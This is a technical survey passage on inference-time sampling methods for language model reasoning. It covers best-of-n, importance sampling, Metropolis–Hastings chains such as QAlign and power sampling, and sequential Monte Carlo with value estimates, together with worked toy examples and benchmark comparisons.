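| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Average score | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

Best-of-4 and the tilted distribution have similar average scores, but best-of-4 returns the worst program and the best program each about half as often as the tilted distribution does. Best-of-4 multiplies the base model's odds of B over A by 8.1, but its odds of D over C by only 1.2. Tilting multiplies both by 2.7, because each step is one more passed test. Best-of-4 also diverges more from the base model than a tilted distribution with the same average score (β is about 0.95). Its divergence is 0.52 nats, which is below the bound of 0.64, while that tilted distribution's is 0.43.

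The target of best-of-n changes rather slowly as n grows. Faria and Smith derive an approximate matching temperature, β, under strong assumptions about the distribution of scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, their formula gives a β of about 0.42s for n = 100 and 0.27s for n = 10,000, so taking a hundred times as many samples lowers the temperature by only about a third.

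### How many samples it takes

None of these methods can return a trace that is missing from the batch. The chance that y appears among n draws is at most n π₀(y), so no rule for choosing from n base samples can raise the probability of any trace more than n-fold, or return a trace to which the base model gives probability zero. This explains the D row of the table. Because 96 per cent of four-sample batches contain no D, no rule could return D from four samples 9 per cent of the time. Even with 1,000 samples, the chance of returning E is at most one in a thousand.

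E also ties with D, so best-of-n with random tie-breaking leaves D 10,000 times as likely as E, just as tilting does. With graded scores, only the top-scoring outputs remain in the low-temperature limit, in their base-model proportions, provided the base model can produce them (*The Tilted Sampling Problem*, 2026). So if E were the better program, perhaps because it handles an input that no test covers, none of these methods would raise its chances relative to D's. A fourth test could break the tie, but it would still take about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing E at all.

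Weighting also reduces the number of useful samples for less extreme targets. The effective sample size measures how many remain, and equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It ranges from close to 1, when one weight dwarfs the rest, to n, when all n weights are equal. For large batches from the toy model, the effective fraction, which is the effective sample size divided by n, is 44 per cent at β = 1, so 100 weighted samples are worth roughly 44 direct draws from π*. The fraction falls to 7 per cent at β = 0.5 and 1.4 per cent at β = 0.25. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π*/π₀ − 1)² under the base model. The effective fraction is the reciprocal of one plus that divergence.

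If a batch contains no D, its estimate of Z is too low and its estimate of the effective sample size is much too high. For example, a batch of 20 samples at β = 0.5 might contain twelve As, six Bs and two Cs, which is about the most typical result. The weights in this batch give an effective fraction of 22 per cent, three times the true figure. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, make a similar criticism of judging accuracy from the variance observed in a sample.

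Their main theorem shows that roughly exp(KL(π* ‖ π₀)) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate importance sampling, as long as log(π*/π₀) stays close to its average for typical draws from π*. For the toy programs this gives 1.5 samples at β = 1, 5 at β = 0.5 and a million for a target that always answers E. The first two are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since the log-ratio varies a lot among the five programs and the theorem allows a margin for that variation. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between the sufficient and necessary sample sizes by giving a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

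The exponential growth in samples matters more for long traces. Suppose a solution has 100 independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 50% of the time while the target gets each one right 90% of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a divergence of 37 nats for this case, so about 10¹⁶ samples are needed. A calculation based on the variance gives 3 × 10²¹, because a few extremely rare traces with enormous weights dominate the variance but matter little to the estimate. Both are impractical. Real reasoning steps are not independent, and a good base model needs far less correction than this, but the divergence still tends to grow with the number of decisions on which the target differs from the base model. Independent sampling also doesn't use the score of one trace to guide the next. This is why Faria and Smith built QAlign, which produces each trace by revising the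 previous one.

### Coverage

The results so far assume that the score is accurate. Huang and colleagues study how well any method can do when the score r̂ is an imperfect estimate of a true reward r. They assume that the score has mean squared error ε² on traces from the base model, and compare a method's average true reward with that of some good distribution q. The coverage coefficient C is the average, under q, of the ratio q(y)/π₀(y). A small C means that the base model produces the traces q favours reasonably often. If q is the tilted distribution, C is one divided by the effective sample fraction, so in the toy example it is 2.3 at β = 1 and 14 at β = 0.5.

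Coverage matters because the scorer is accurate only on the kinds of samples the base model tends to produce. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a scorer with error ε on base samples can have an average error of up to √C × ε on samples from q. Huang and colleagues prove a matching limit on every method that samples and scores. When C is at least 16, there are problems on which any such method falls short of q by at least a quarter of √C × ε, however much compute it uses.

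Best-of-n doesn't generally reach this limit. The upper bound on its shortfall has one term that shrinks like C/n, as the batch becomes more likely to contain a good trace, and another that grows like √n × ε, as the search reaches rare traces that the scorer misjudges. The best choice of n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n cannot guarantee a better rate, because on some problems it does no better even with an ideal choice of n.

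When the largest value of q/π₀ is small, and not just its average, best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the general limit up to a logarithmic factor. In the important case of pass/fail tasks, if q is the base model restricted to correct traces, every correct trace has the same ratio, one divided by the pass rate, so the average and maximum are equal. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so for them the theory gives little reason to replace best-of-n.

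Huang and colleagues nevertheless propose a replacement with weights proportional to max(0, r̂ − λ), where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add to one. These weights come from penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. They rise linearly with the score, not exponentially, so rejection sampling needs a number of draws proportional to r_max/β, up to logarithmic factors. In the toy example with β = 0.1, the cutoff is 1.1, so the sampler never returns A or B, and it returns C 81 per cent of the time and D 19 per cent. The method achieves the general limit, and extra samples can't push it below its guarantee. In their 2025 experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, its results often differed only slightly from those of best-of-n. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model and 8,192 samples per problem, best-of-n raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems,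 by 41.7 per cent relative to single samples, and the new method by 41.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the difference was small because the tasks were pass/fail.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is the wrong measure of success for graded scores. Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, which determine the order of responses more firmly than the scale of their rewards. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by how often the returned response beats a base sample, and the scorer's error by how often it misjudges a pair of base samples. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This is again because best-of-n multiplies the probability of any response by at most n, and so multiplies the rate of misjudged comparisons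 by at most about n. The examples where best-of-n fails in the earlier analysis rely on a few rare responses with large rewards, which hardly affect a win rate.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures. A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it loses information if the rewards have a meaningful scale, such as the number of tests passed. For pass/fail tasks the two measures agree up to a constant factor, so the choice between them matters mainly for essays, dialogue and other graded work.

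Sriraman and Block also offer a simple fix for the dependence on n, which is to sample many responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. As the number of samples grows, the output converges to a fixed distribution, as it does in importance sampling. Here that distribution is the base model restricted to its top 1/M by score, so with M = 10 the toy model would return C 90 per cent of the time and D 10 per cent. The user still has to choose M.

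### When checking is the expensive part

Many systems use two verifiers. One scores every trace with little compute, and the other, such as a long hidden test suite, takes much more compute but settles whether a trace is right. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) analyzes when a trace is worth checking. If the chance of passing at each score were known, the best policy would be to check a trace only when its chance of passing is above a threshold. Checking a trace with chance h of passing saves, on average, h times the expected compute of starting again, so the check is worthwhile only if that saving exceeds the compute used by the check.

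Suppose that generating and scoring a program takes 1 unit of compute and the full check takes 10. Programs that pass all three quick tests have a 90 per cent chance of passing the full check, those that pass exactly two have a 10 per cent chance, and the rest always fail. With the toy model's probabilities, fully checking only the programs that pass all three tests takes 122 units per verified success, while also checking those that pass two takes 111. If the full check takes 20 units instead, the stricter rule takes less compute, at 133 units per success compared with 167.

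In practice the pass chances are unknown and differ between problems, so no single n suits them all. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm gradually enlarges the pool of samples and checks the top-ranked ones, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. They prove that its expected work is at most 154 times that of the ideal policy. This bound is too loose to be of much practical use, but it holds for every problem the model can solve at all. They also prove that without some assumption about how scores relate to correctness, any method will in some cases need far more work than the ideal policy. In experiments on HMMT competition mathematics and LiveCodeBench programming problems, the most economical fixed policy that solved every problem needed on average 2.9 and 5.5 times as much work as the algorithm. With the same amount of work as the algorithm, the best fixed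 policies succeeded in 74 and 88 per cent of trials. These comparisons covered only problems for which the model had produced at least one correct candidate.

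## Markov chains over complete reasoning traces

In a Markov chain, unlike in independent sampling, each trace depends on the one before it. The sampler starts from one trace, proposes a change, and uses the score to decide whether to keep it. Over a long enough run, the share of steps the chain spends on each trace matches the tilted distribution π*. Much of the work since 2025 concerns how long the run must be and how to shorten it.

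### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Suppose the chain is at trace y, and a proposal rule suggests y′ with probability q(y′ | y). The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the suggestion with probability

min( 1, π*(y′) q(y | y′) / ( π*(y) q(y′ | y) ) )

If the sampler rejects y′, it stays at y and counts y again. The rule uses the target probabilities only as a ratio, so Z cancels. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the original version in 1953, and W. K. Hastings extended it in 1970 to proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other.

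To see why it works, suppose the chain already follows π*. The probability of being at y and then moving to y′ is π*(y) × q(y′ | y) × the acceptance probability, which multiplies out to

min( π*(y) q(y′ | y), π*(y′) q(y | y′) )

Swapping y and y′ leaves this expression unchanged, so the chain moves from y to y′ as often as it moves back. This property, called detailed balance, means that a chain distributed as π* stays that way. A chain that starts elsewhere converges to π* as long as it can eventually reach every trace and does not cycle with a fixed period.

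### Regenerating the end of a trace

The proposal that Faria and Smith use in QAlign comes from QUEST, a 2024 method for machine translation. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a position i uniformly from the |y| tokens of the current trace.
2. Keep the tokens before i, and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Score the new trace y′, then accept or reject it.

Call the kept prefix p, the old ending s and the new ending s′. The probability of proposing y′ with this cut is π₀(s′ | p)/|y|, and the probability of the reverse proposal is π₀(s | p)/|y′|. The ratio in the acceptance rule is therefore

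[ π₀(p) π₀(s′ | p) exp(r(y′)/β) / ( π₀(p) π₀(s | p) exp(r(y)/β) ) ] × [ π₀(s | p) / π₀(s′ | p) ] × |y| / |y′|

The prefix probability cancels within the first bracket, and the probabilities of the two endings cancel between the first bracket and the second. What remains is

acceptance probability = min( 1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × old length / new length )

The base model's probabilities still influence the sampler through the proposals, because the model generates probable endings more often. The sampler doesn't need to compute token probabilities, so it can work with a model whose interface returns only text, provided the interface lets the user supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

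The length ratio corrects for the fact that a longer trace has more places to cut, which makes each particular cut less likely. When the scores are equal, the sampler accepts a trace 25 per cent longer than the current one with probability 0.8. Without the correction, the chain would converge to a distribution that overrepresents traces in proportion to their length.

In the toy example, if all the programs have the same length and β = 1, a proposed move from program A, which passes no tests, to C, which passes two, has a ratio of e², or 7.4, and is always accepted. A move from D, which passes three tests, to B, which passes one, has a ratio of e⁻² and is accepted 13.5 per cent of the time. A move from D to A is accepted 5 per cent of the time.

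Detailed balance is easy to check when every cut falls at the first token, so that each proposal is a fresh program. A has a probability of 0.263 under the target, and the model proposes C 9 per cent of the time, so 2.4 per cent of all steps go from A to C. C has a probability of 0.29, the model proposes A 60 per cent of the time, and the sampler accepts 13.5 per cent of those proposals, so 2.4 per cent of all steps also go from C to A.

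### What the current trace contributes

With fresh proposals, the sampler does not use the current trace to choose what to try next. The model takes about 100 steps to write D, and the chain then stays there for about ten steps because it rejects most alternatives. Importance sampling has much the same effect when it gives D a weight 8.8 times the average. The chain also converges no faster than rejection sampling. At β = 1, each step has a 1 in 8.8 chance of producing an exact draw from π*, and rejection sampling needs 8.8 draws on average.

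Keeping a prefix can change this, but only if traces that share a prefix tend to have related scores. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Fresh draws produce a fully correct solution once in 1,024 attempts on average. Now suppose the score is the number of steps before the first mistake, the sampler cuts traces only at the start of a step, and β is so low that it never accepts a lower score. The chain then keeps a good opening while the model tries new endings, and it reaches a correct solution after 58 proposals on average.

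The advantage disappears if that score is replaced with pass or fail on the final answer. All failing traces then have the same score, however good their openings, so the sampler accepts every move among them and discards good openings as readily as bad ones. On average, it needs at least as many proposals as independent sampling needs draws, although each proposal regenerates only about half the text.

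A chain that keeps prefixes can also exceed the n-fold limit on independent sampling, because later proposals no longer come from the base model's distribution over whole traces. In the ten-step example, 59 independent draws would include a correct solution less than 6 per cent of the time.

### QAlign's experiments

Faria and Smith tested QAlign in April 2025, first with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for mathematics. They built the reward model from the same Llama model and trained it on 64 pairs of responses per problem, using the known answers to decide which response in each pair was better. They set β = 1, which made the sampler accept about half its proposals on a small sample of training problems. QAlign's final output is the most common answer among the traces in the chain. The comparison methods each generated 4,096 solutions per problem.

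On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as computation increased, and its final accuracy was 35 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of a single sample. Majority voting levelled off early. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign at intermediate budgets, but then its errors began to rise. On GSM-Symbolic, which alters GSM8K problems by changing numbers and adding redundant clauses, QAlign's relative gain over a single sample was 98 per cent, but it only matched majority voting, which doesn't use the reward model. The chain therefore performed well despite an unreliable reward model, but the reward model did not improve the final result.

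The second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned model from Tülu 3, an openly documented model family, with a general-purpose reward model. Each method sampled 1,024 solutions. The last row of the table shows majority voting with a version of the same model that had also been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
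| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 62.3 |
| Weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 67.1 |
| Majority vote, DPO model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 65.6 |

The most informative comparison is with weighted voting, which also converges to the most probable answer under π*. QAlign's 5-point lead on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, suggests that the chain approximates the target better with the same number of samples. QAlign's lead over the DPO model is less convincing. The DPO model scores slightly higher on three of the five benchmarks, and QAlign's higher average comes from MATH500 and TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions.

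For traces of N tokens, a chain of T samples generates about (T + 1)N/2 tokens, compared with TN for independent sampling. But each proposal must wait for the previous decision, so the chain can take much longer on hardware that could generate hundreds of independent traces at once. The comparison leaves out DPO's training computation, which is done only once, whereas QAlign generates the equivalent of 512 full responses for every question.

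### Power sampling

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025) applies a similar chain to the power distribution with α = 4, so it needs no verifier. The sampler builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Add a block with low-temperature decoding, dividing the logits by 1/α.
2. Pick a random cut anywhere in the text so far, regenerate from there to the end of the newest block, and accept or reject the result. Do this ten times.
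3. Go on to the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

At each stage, the target is the probability of the text so far, raised to the power α. This target ignores what might follow an opening, so it gives openings different probabilities than the final target does. It is meant to give the next stage a sensible starting point, and later cuts can still fall in earlier blocks.

The proposals come from low-temperature decoding instead of the base model, so the simple acceptance rule no longer applies. The powers of π₀ cancel, and the acceptance ratio becomes the product of the per-token normalising constants of low-temperature decoding along the new ending, divided by the same product along the old one. Each constant is near 1 where the model puts almost all its probability on one next token, and small where it spreads probability over many. The chain is therefore more likely to accept endings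 along which the model's next-token probabilities are concentrated.

In the earlier two-token example, the constant was 1 after token A and 1/3 after token B. A move from the A response to a B response therefore succeeds one time in three, and the reverse move always succeeds. This lowers the share of B responses from 69 per cent under low-temperature decoding to 43 per cent, the correct share under the power distribution. The calculation uses the model's token probabilities, so power sampling, unlike QAlign, cannot run through an interface that returns only text.

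Karan and Du compared their sampler with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem and trains the model towards the better ones. The GRPO training used problems from MATH. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval, and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. It also includes 2026 reruns from *Sample Where You Struggle*, by Guo, Guo and colleagues, and from another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, by Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu used somewhat different settings for HumanEval and GPQA Diamond.

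| Method | Run by | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature decoding | Karan and Du | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | Karan and Du | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | Karan and Du | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Low-temperature decoding | Zhou and colleagues | 68.3 | 55.8 | 33.1 |
| Power sampling | Zhou and colleagues | 73.1 | 59.8 | 32.4 |
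| Power sampling | Guo and colleagues | 72.1 | 55.1 | 33.9 |

In the original experiment, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on the kind of problem GRPO had trained on, and beat it on programming. But low-temperature decoding, which needs no Markov chain, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. The largest reported margin over GRPO was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where power sampling scored 73.2 per cent and GRPO scored 13.4. That margin reflects the training run more than the sampler, because GRPO training had lowered the model's score from 21.3 per cent.

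Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of k samples was correct. By this measure, power sampling outperformed GRPO for every k greater than one. GRPO's success rate levelled off as k grew, while power sampling's eventually matched the base model's. GRPO had concentrated its answers in a narrow, high-probability region. Power sampling also favoured probable traces but kept more variety among them.

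### Attempts to reproduce the gains

The reruns in the table support a gain of about 5 points over low-temperature decoding on MATH500, but not the original result on GPQA. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, power sampling scored slightly below low-temperature decoding on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling, low-temperature decoding and power sampling all scored between 29.4 and 29.5 per cent. GPQA scores are also noisy, because Guo and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4 points between runs of the same sampler, which is more than the original gain.

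*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a clearer failure. It applied the same chain to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 both scored 10.0 per cent, while greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, scored 11.1. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8 per cent, above ordinary sampling's 9.6 but about level with greedy decoding.

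The chain also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12 to 22 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition from 7 to 13 per cent. This is a plausible side effect of the target. Once a model has started repeating itself, it usually assigns the next repetition a high probability, and power sampling favours high-probability text.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, explain when a larger α should help. Let P be the probability of a correct answer under the power distribution, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct traces minus that of incorrect ones. Then

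dP/dα = P(1 − P) δ

Sharpening helps as long as correct traces are on average the more probable ones, and hurts when they are less probable. The sign of δ can change as α grows, so the best exponent may lie in the middle. On 20 MATH500 problems, Xiao and colleagues compared each fixed exponent with the best exponent for each problem. The usual choice of α = 4 fell short by 17 points on average, and α = 2 by 13. (With 16 samples at each setting, picking the best of five exponents exaggerates these gaps somewhat.)

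The adaptive method raises α when the answers that samples agree on also tend to have high log-probabilities, and lowers it when those answers tend to have low ones. It scored 81.4 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8 per cent for the fixed exponent. But the adaptive method votes over answers from several chains, while the fixed-exponent score comes from a single chain, so an unknown part of the gain is due to voting.

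### Where to cut

Most tokens in a trace carry out earlier decisions. If the choice to use induction comes at token 10 of a 1,000-token proof, a cut at a uniformly random position revisits that choice only 1 per cent of the time, and ten steps have about a 10 per cent chance of revisiting it at least once. Karan and Du's stages help somewhat, because the first ten steps all cut within the first 192 tokens. At that point, however, the sampler scores an opening only by the probability of those 192 tokens.

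A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its distribution is close to the target, whatever trace it started from. Zhou and colleagues try to shorten it by cutting traces where the model was unsure. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. Their sampler chooses among positions where entropy has just risen, with probability proportional to the fourth power of the rise.

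Because the chance of choosing a given cut now depends on the trace, the acceptance ratio needs an extra factor, the probability of choosing that cut in the new trace divided by its probability in the old one. This factor keeps the target distribution the same. Strictly, every position must also have some chance of being chosen, which adding a small uniform probability can guarantee.

There is reasonable evidence that rises in entropy mark real decisions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label cuts on MATH500 without telling it which method had made them. It labelled 19.6 per cent of the entropy-based cuts as decision points, compared with 5.6 per cent of the uniform ones.

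They also prove a result about mixing time on an idealised tree of traces. Each path has k decisions, all complete paths have roughly equal probability, and entropy rises by the same amount at every decision and nowhere else. The entropy-based chain mixes in a number of steps proportional to k. The uniform chain needs at least on the order of T/b steps, where T is the length of the trace and b is the position of the first decision. For a 1,000-token trace with five decisions and the first at token 10, k is 5 and T/b is 100.

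The proof shows that entropy-based cuts can beat uniform ones, but not that keeping a prefix beats starting again. It relies entirely on cuts at the first decision, which happen once in k steps and redraw everything that can vary. A sampler that redrew the whole trace at every step would mix in a number of steps that does not depend on k, because the theorem assumes that the proposal model already produces whole traces in nearly the right proportions.

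Entropy-based cuts raised MATH500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 73.1 to 79.0 per cent. Other gains were smaller. Zhou and colleagues compared entropy-based cuts with uniform cuts on two models and three benchmarks, and found a statistically significant improvement in two of the six comparisons. The differences in the other four could be due to chance, and uniform cuts scored higher in one of them.

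They also gave independent sampling the same number of tokens as the chain and picked the trace with the highest average log-probability per token. On MATH500, the entropy-based chain scored 78.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.1 with Qwen3-8B-Base, while the better of two best-of-n versions scored 75.7 and 78.2. On AIME 2026 with Qwen3-8B-Base, the chain scored 9.9 and best-of-n scored 9.7. The chain therefore improves on best-of-n, but by much less than a comparison with a single sample suggests. Choosing by average log-probability also favours different traces than the power distribution does, so the test doesn't compare the samplers alone.

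### Reducing the computation

Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for their average MATH500 response of 679 tokens. This multiplier is proportional to response length, so it reaches 40 at the 3,072-token limit.

Guo and colleagues save computation by rewriting only the uncertain parts of a trace. Their sampler skips any block in which entropy never rises above a threshold. In the other blocks, it starts each rewrite at or just before a high-entropy token and generates five candidate endings in parallel. It computes the usual acceptance ratio for each ending and picks one with probability proportional to that ratio. It then accepts the chosen ending with probability min(1, W/(W − w + 1)), where w is the chosen ending's ratio and W is the sum of all five.

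One version rewrites only within the current block. Over eight runs on MATH500, it scored between 73.0 and 73.8 per cent at the recommended thresholds and ran 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast as uniform cuts, which scored 72.1 per cent. On HumanEval it ran more than nine times as fast, with no significant difference in accuracy. A second version, which can also rewrite earlier blocks, reached about 74.5 per cent on MATH500 but was only 10 to 20 per cent faster than uniform cuts.

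The method leaves out the correction for unequal cut probabilities, so it no longer targets the power distribution exactly. Guo and colleagues found that the effect of the missing factor was centred on zero. But in 1.4 per cent of the moves accepted by a single-candidate version, the reverse move was impossible, which breaks detailed balance. They also reimplemented a 2025 scheme that uses smaller blocks where the model is uncertain. This scheme ran slightly slower than the uniform sampler because smaller blocks require more rounds of rewriting.

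*Scalable Power Sampling* does not use a Markov chain. For each candidate next token, it samples a few continuations to estimate the sum over completions that the power distribution requires. It multiplies this estimate by the token's low-temperature weight and uses the results to choose the next token. In Zhou and colleagues' implementation, with eight candidates and eight continuations for each, the method scored 78.2 per cent on MATH500, close to the entropy-based chain's score, but took nearly twice as long.

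Particle methods, which extend many partial traces in parallel, are another option. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to the chain's at 7 to 40 times the speed. Zhou and colleagues, using their own implementation, found that the two methods took about the same time. Such comparisons depend heavily on the software and on how well each method uses the hardware.

### Why convergence guarantees say little about short chains

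The convergence theorem applies as the number of steps goes to infinity, and gives no rate. In the toy example at β = 0.25, D has a probability of 85 per cent under the target. A chain that starts from a base sample is at D only about 10 per cent of the time after ten fresh proposals, because it has usually never drawn D. Such a chain would probably be at C and rejecting nearly every proposal, which looks just like convergence to an observer.

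Experiments with power sampling show the same problem. Zhou and colleagues' uniform and entropy-based samplers have the same target distribution, so their traces would have the same distribution of log-probabilities if both had converged. But the entropy-based traces were noticeably more probable, so at least one sampler had not converged. Karan and Du found little improvement beyond ten steps per block. However, when Guo and colleagues ran a single-candidate version of their sampler for 50 steps instead of ten, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 71.6 to 75.1 per cent.

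A short chain can still be useful, since its output may be better than a base sample long before its distribution is close to the target. But a fixed target makes poor results easier to diagnose only if the chain has converged, which rules out the sampler as the cause. If a ten-step chain gives bad answers, the cause may be the score, the base model, β or the number of steps, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish among them.

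### Letting the model revise its own trace

A natural improvement would be to show the model its current trace and ask it to find and fix the mistake. This could use information that suffix resampling ignores, such as which test failed. However, Faria and Smith point out that the simple acceptance rule depends on proposals that come from the base model. With a reviser, the ratio becomes

exp((r_new − r_old)/β) × π₀(y′)/π₀(y) × q(y | y′)/q(y′ | y)

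and nothing more cancels. The sampler needs the base model's probabilities for both traces, the probability of the revision, and the probability that the reviser would turn the new trace back into the old one. If the reviser writes a critique before its new answer, even the forward probability is a sum over every critique it might have written.

Even when the sampler can compute the reverse probability, a low value can make it reject most repairs. Suppose the reviser turns A into D half the time but turns D back into A only once in 1,000 attempts. At β = 1, the ratio for the repair is 20 × 1/60 × 0.002, so the sampler accepts it about once in 1,500 proposals. This low rate is correct because the target makes D only a third as probable as A, and a chain that accepted every repair would spend nearly all its time at D. At β = 0.25, the target strongly favours D, and the sampler always accepts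 the same repair.

Someone who only wants a working program could reasonably accept the repair at any β, but the procedure would then be a search for high scores and would no longer sample from π*. The search also depends on the model recognising its own mistakes, and Faria and Smith cite evidence that even strong models of the time often failed to do so.

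## Scoring unfinished traces

Independent sampling and the Markov chains above score only complete traces. If the first line of a proof makes success impossible, the model still writes the remaining thousand tokens before the verifier returns a low score. But the tilted distribution π* also determines how a trace should begin, and we can derive the probability it gives to each next token.

### The exact next-token rule

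Call an unfinished trace a prefix p, and write pv for the same prefix with token v added. The value function ψ(p) is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the complete traces y that the base model writes when it continues from p. Under π*, the total probability of all traces that begin with p is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z over those traces, which equals π₀(p) ψ(p)/Z. Dividing the same expression for pv by the one for p gives

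π*(v | p) = π₀(v | p) × ψ(pv) / ψ(p)

The rule multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the factor by which that token changes the value. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole trace cancels the intermediate values and leaves π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where exp(r(y)/β) is the value of the finished trace and Z is the value of the empty prefix. This is π*(y), so sampling one token at a time with this rule gives exact draws from π*.

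The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add to one, so ψ obeys a recursion:

ψ(p) = the sum over v of π₀(v | p) ψ(pv)

In words, the value of a prefix is the base model's average of the values one token later.

Suppose the toy programs A and D begin with "def", and B and C begin with "import". At β = 1, the value of "def" is 1.31, the value of "import" is 3.80, and Z is 2.28. The base model starts with "def" 61 per cent of the time. The rule lowers this to 0.61 × 1.31/2.28, or 35 per cent, which is the combined probability of A and D under the target.

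These ratios give guidance at every step even when the verifier only passes or fails finished traces. In the ten-step solution, the base model gets each step right half the time. If the target is the base model restricted to correct solutions, the value of a prefix is its chance of success, which doubles with each correct step and drops to zero at the first mistake. A sampler with exact values would reject each wrong step at once and write about 20 steps on average, whereas independent sampling needs an average of 1,024 whole solutions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. With exact values, the work depends on how far π* departs from the base model at any single step rather than over the whole trace, where the departure can be exponentially larger.

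Nobody has exact values of ψ. For the empty prefix, ψ equals Z, and for a longer prefix it is the same kind of sum over all possible completions. The recursion doesn't help directly, because the number of prefixes also grows exponentially. Practical methods therefore learn an approximation to ψ or estimate it by sampling.

### Values and average scores

Many step scorers instead estimate the average final score after a given prefix. Suppose one prefix always leads to a score of 1, and another leads to a score of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise to 0. The first prefix has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.6. But at β = 1, ψ is higher for the second, at 0.2 × e³ + 0.8, or about 4.8, compared with e, or about 2.7, for the first. Exponentiating the average does not fix this, because it gives the second prefix only e^0.6, or about 1.8.

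The two rankings agree in this example when β is above about 2.2. In general, β log ψ is close to the average score when β is high and close to the best reachable score when β is low. Zhao and colleagues point out that β log ψ is the "soft value" of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and that the recursion for ψ is the corresponding Bellman equation. Since ψ depends on β, it has to be estimated again whenever β changes.

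For pass/fail scores, the average score is enough to compute ψ. If the base model passes with probability P after a given prefix, then ψ = 1 + P(exp(1/β) − 1), so a calibrated estimate of P can be converted into an estimate of ψ. The conversion matters because doubling P does not double ψ. At β = 1, raising P from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies ψ by only 1.15.

A scorer that rates whether the steps so far are correct, like the one Lightman and colleagues trained, measures neither quantity. The steps can all be correct and still lead to a calculation that the model usually gets wrong.

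### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo uses an estimate of ψ, written ψ̂ here, to manage a population of K partial traces, called particles. In Zhao and colleagues' version, each step works as follows:

1. Extend every particle by one token v, drawn from the base model or from some other proposal q.
2. Give each particle the weight (π₀(v | p)/q(v | p)) × ψ̂(pv)/ψ̂(p).
3. Draw K particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising particles get several copies, and poor ones tend to disappear.
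4. At the last token, use the verifier's actual exp(r/β) in place of ψ̂(pv), and return one finished trace with probability proportional to its final weight.

If two of four particles begin with "def" and two with "import", step 3 leaves on average about one "def" and three "import". If a "def" particle then becomes D, its final weight is 20.1/1.31, or 15.3, because the value of "def" already included the small chance of reaching D. If ψ̂ had been too high for "def", the same division would lower the final weights of "def" programs to compensate.

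Because of this final correction, a poor ψ̂ makes the method less efficient without changing its target. The output approaches π* as K grows, and the product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of Z whatever ψ̂ is. Without resampling, the method reduces to importance sampling. But the final correction applies only to particles that survive to the end. If ψ̂ underrates a good opening, resampling can remove all its copies early, and later steps cannot recover them.

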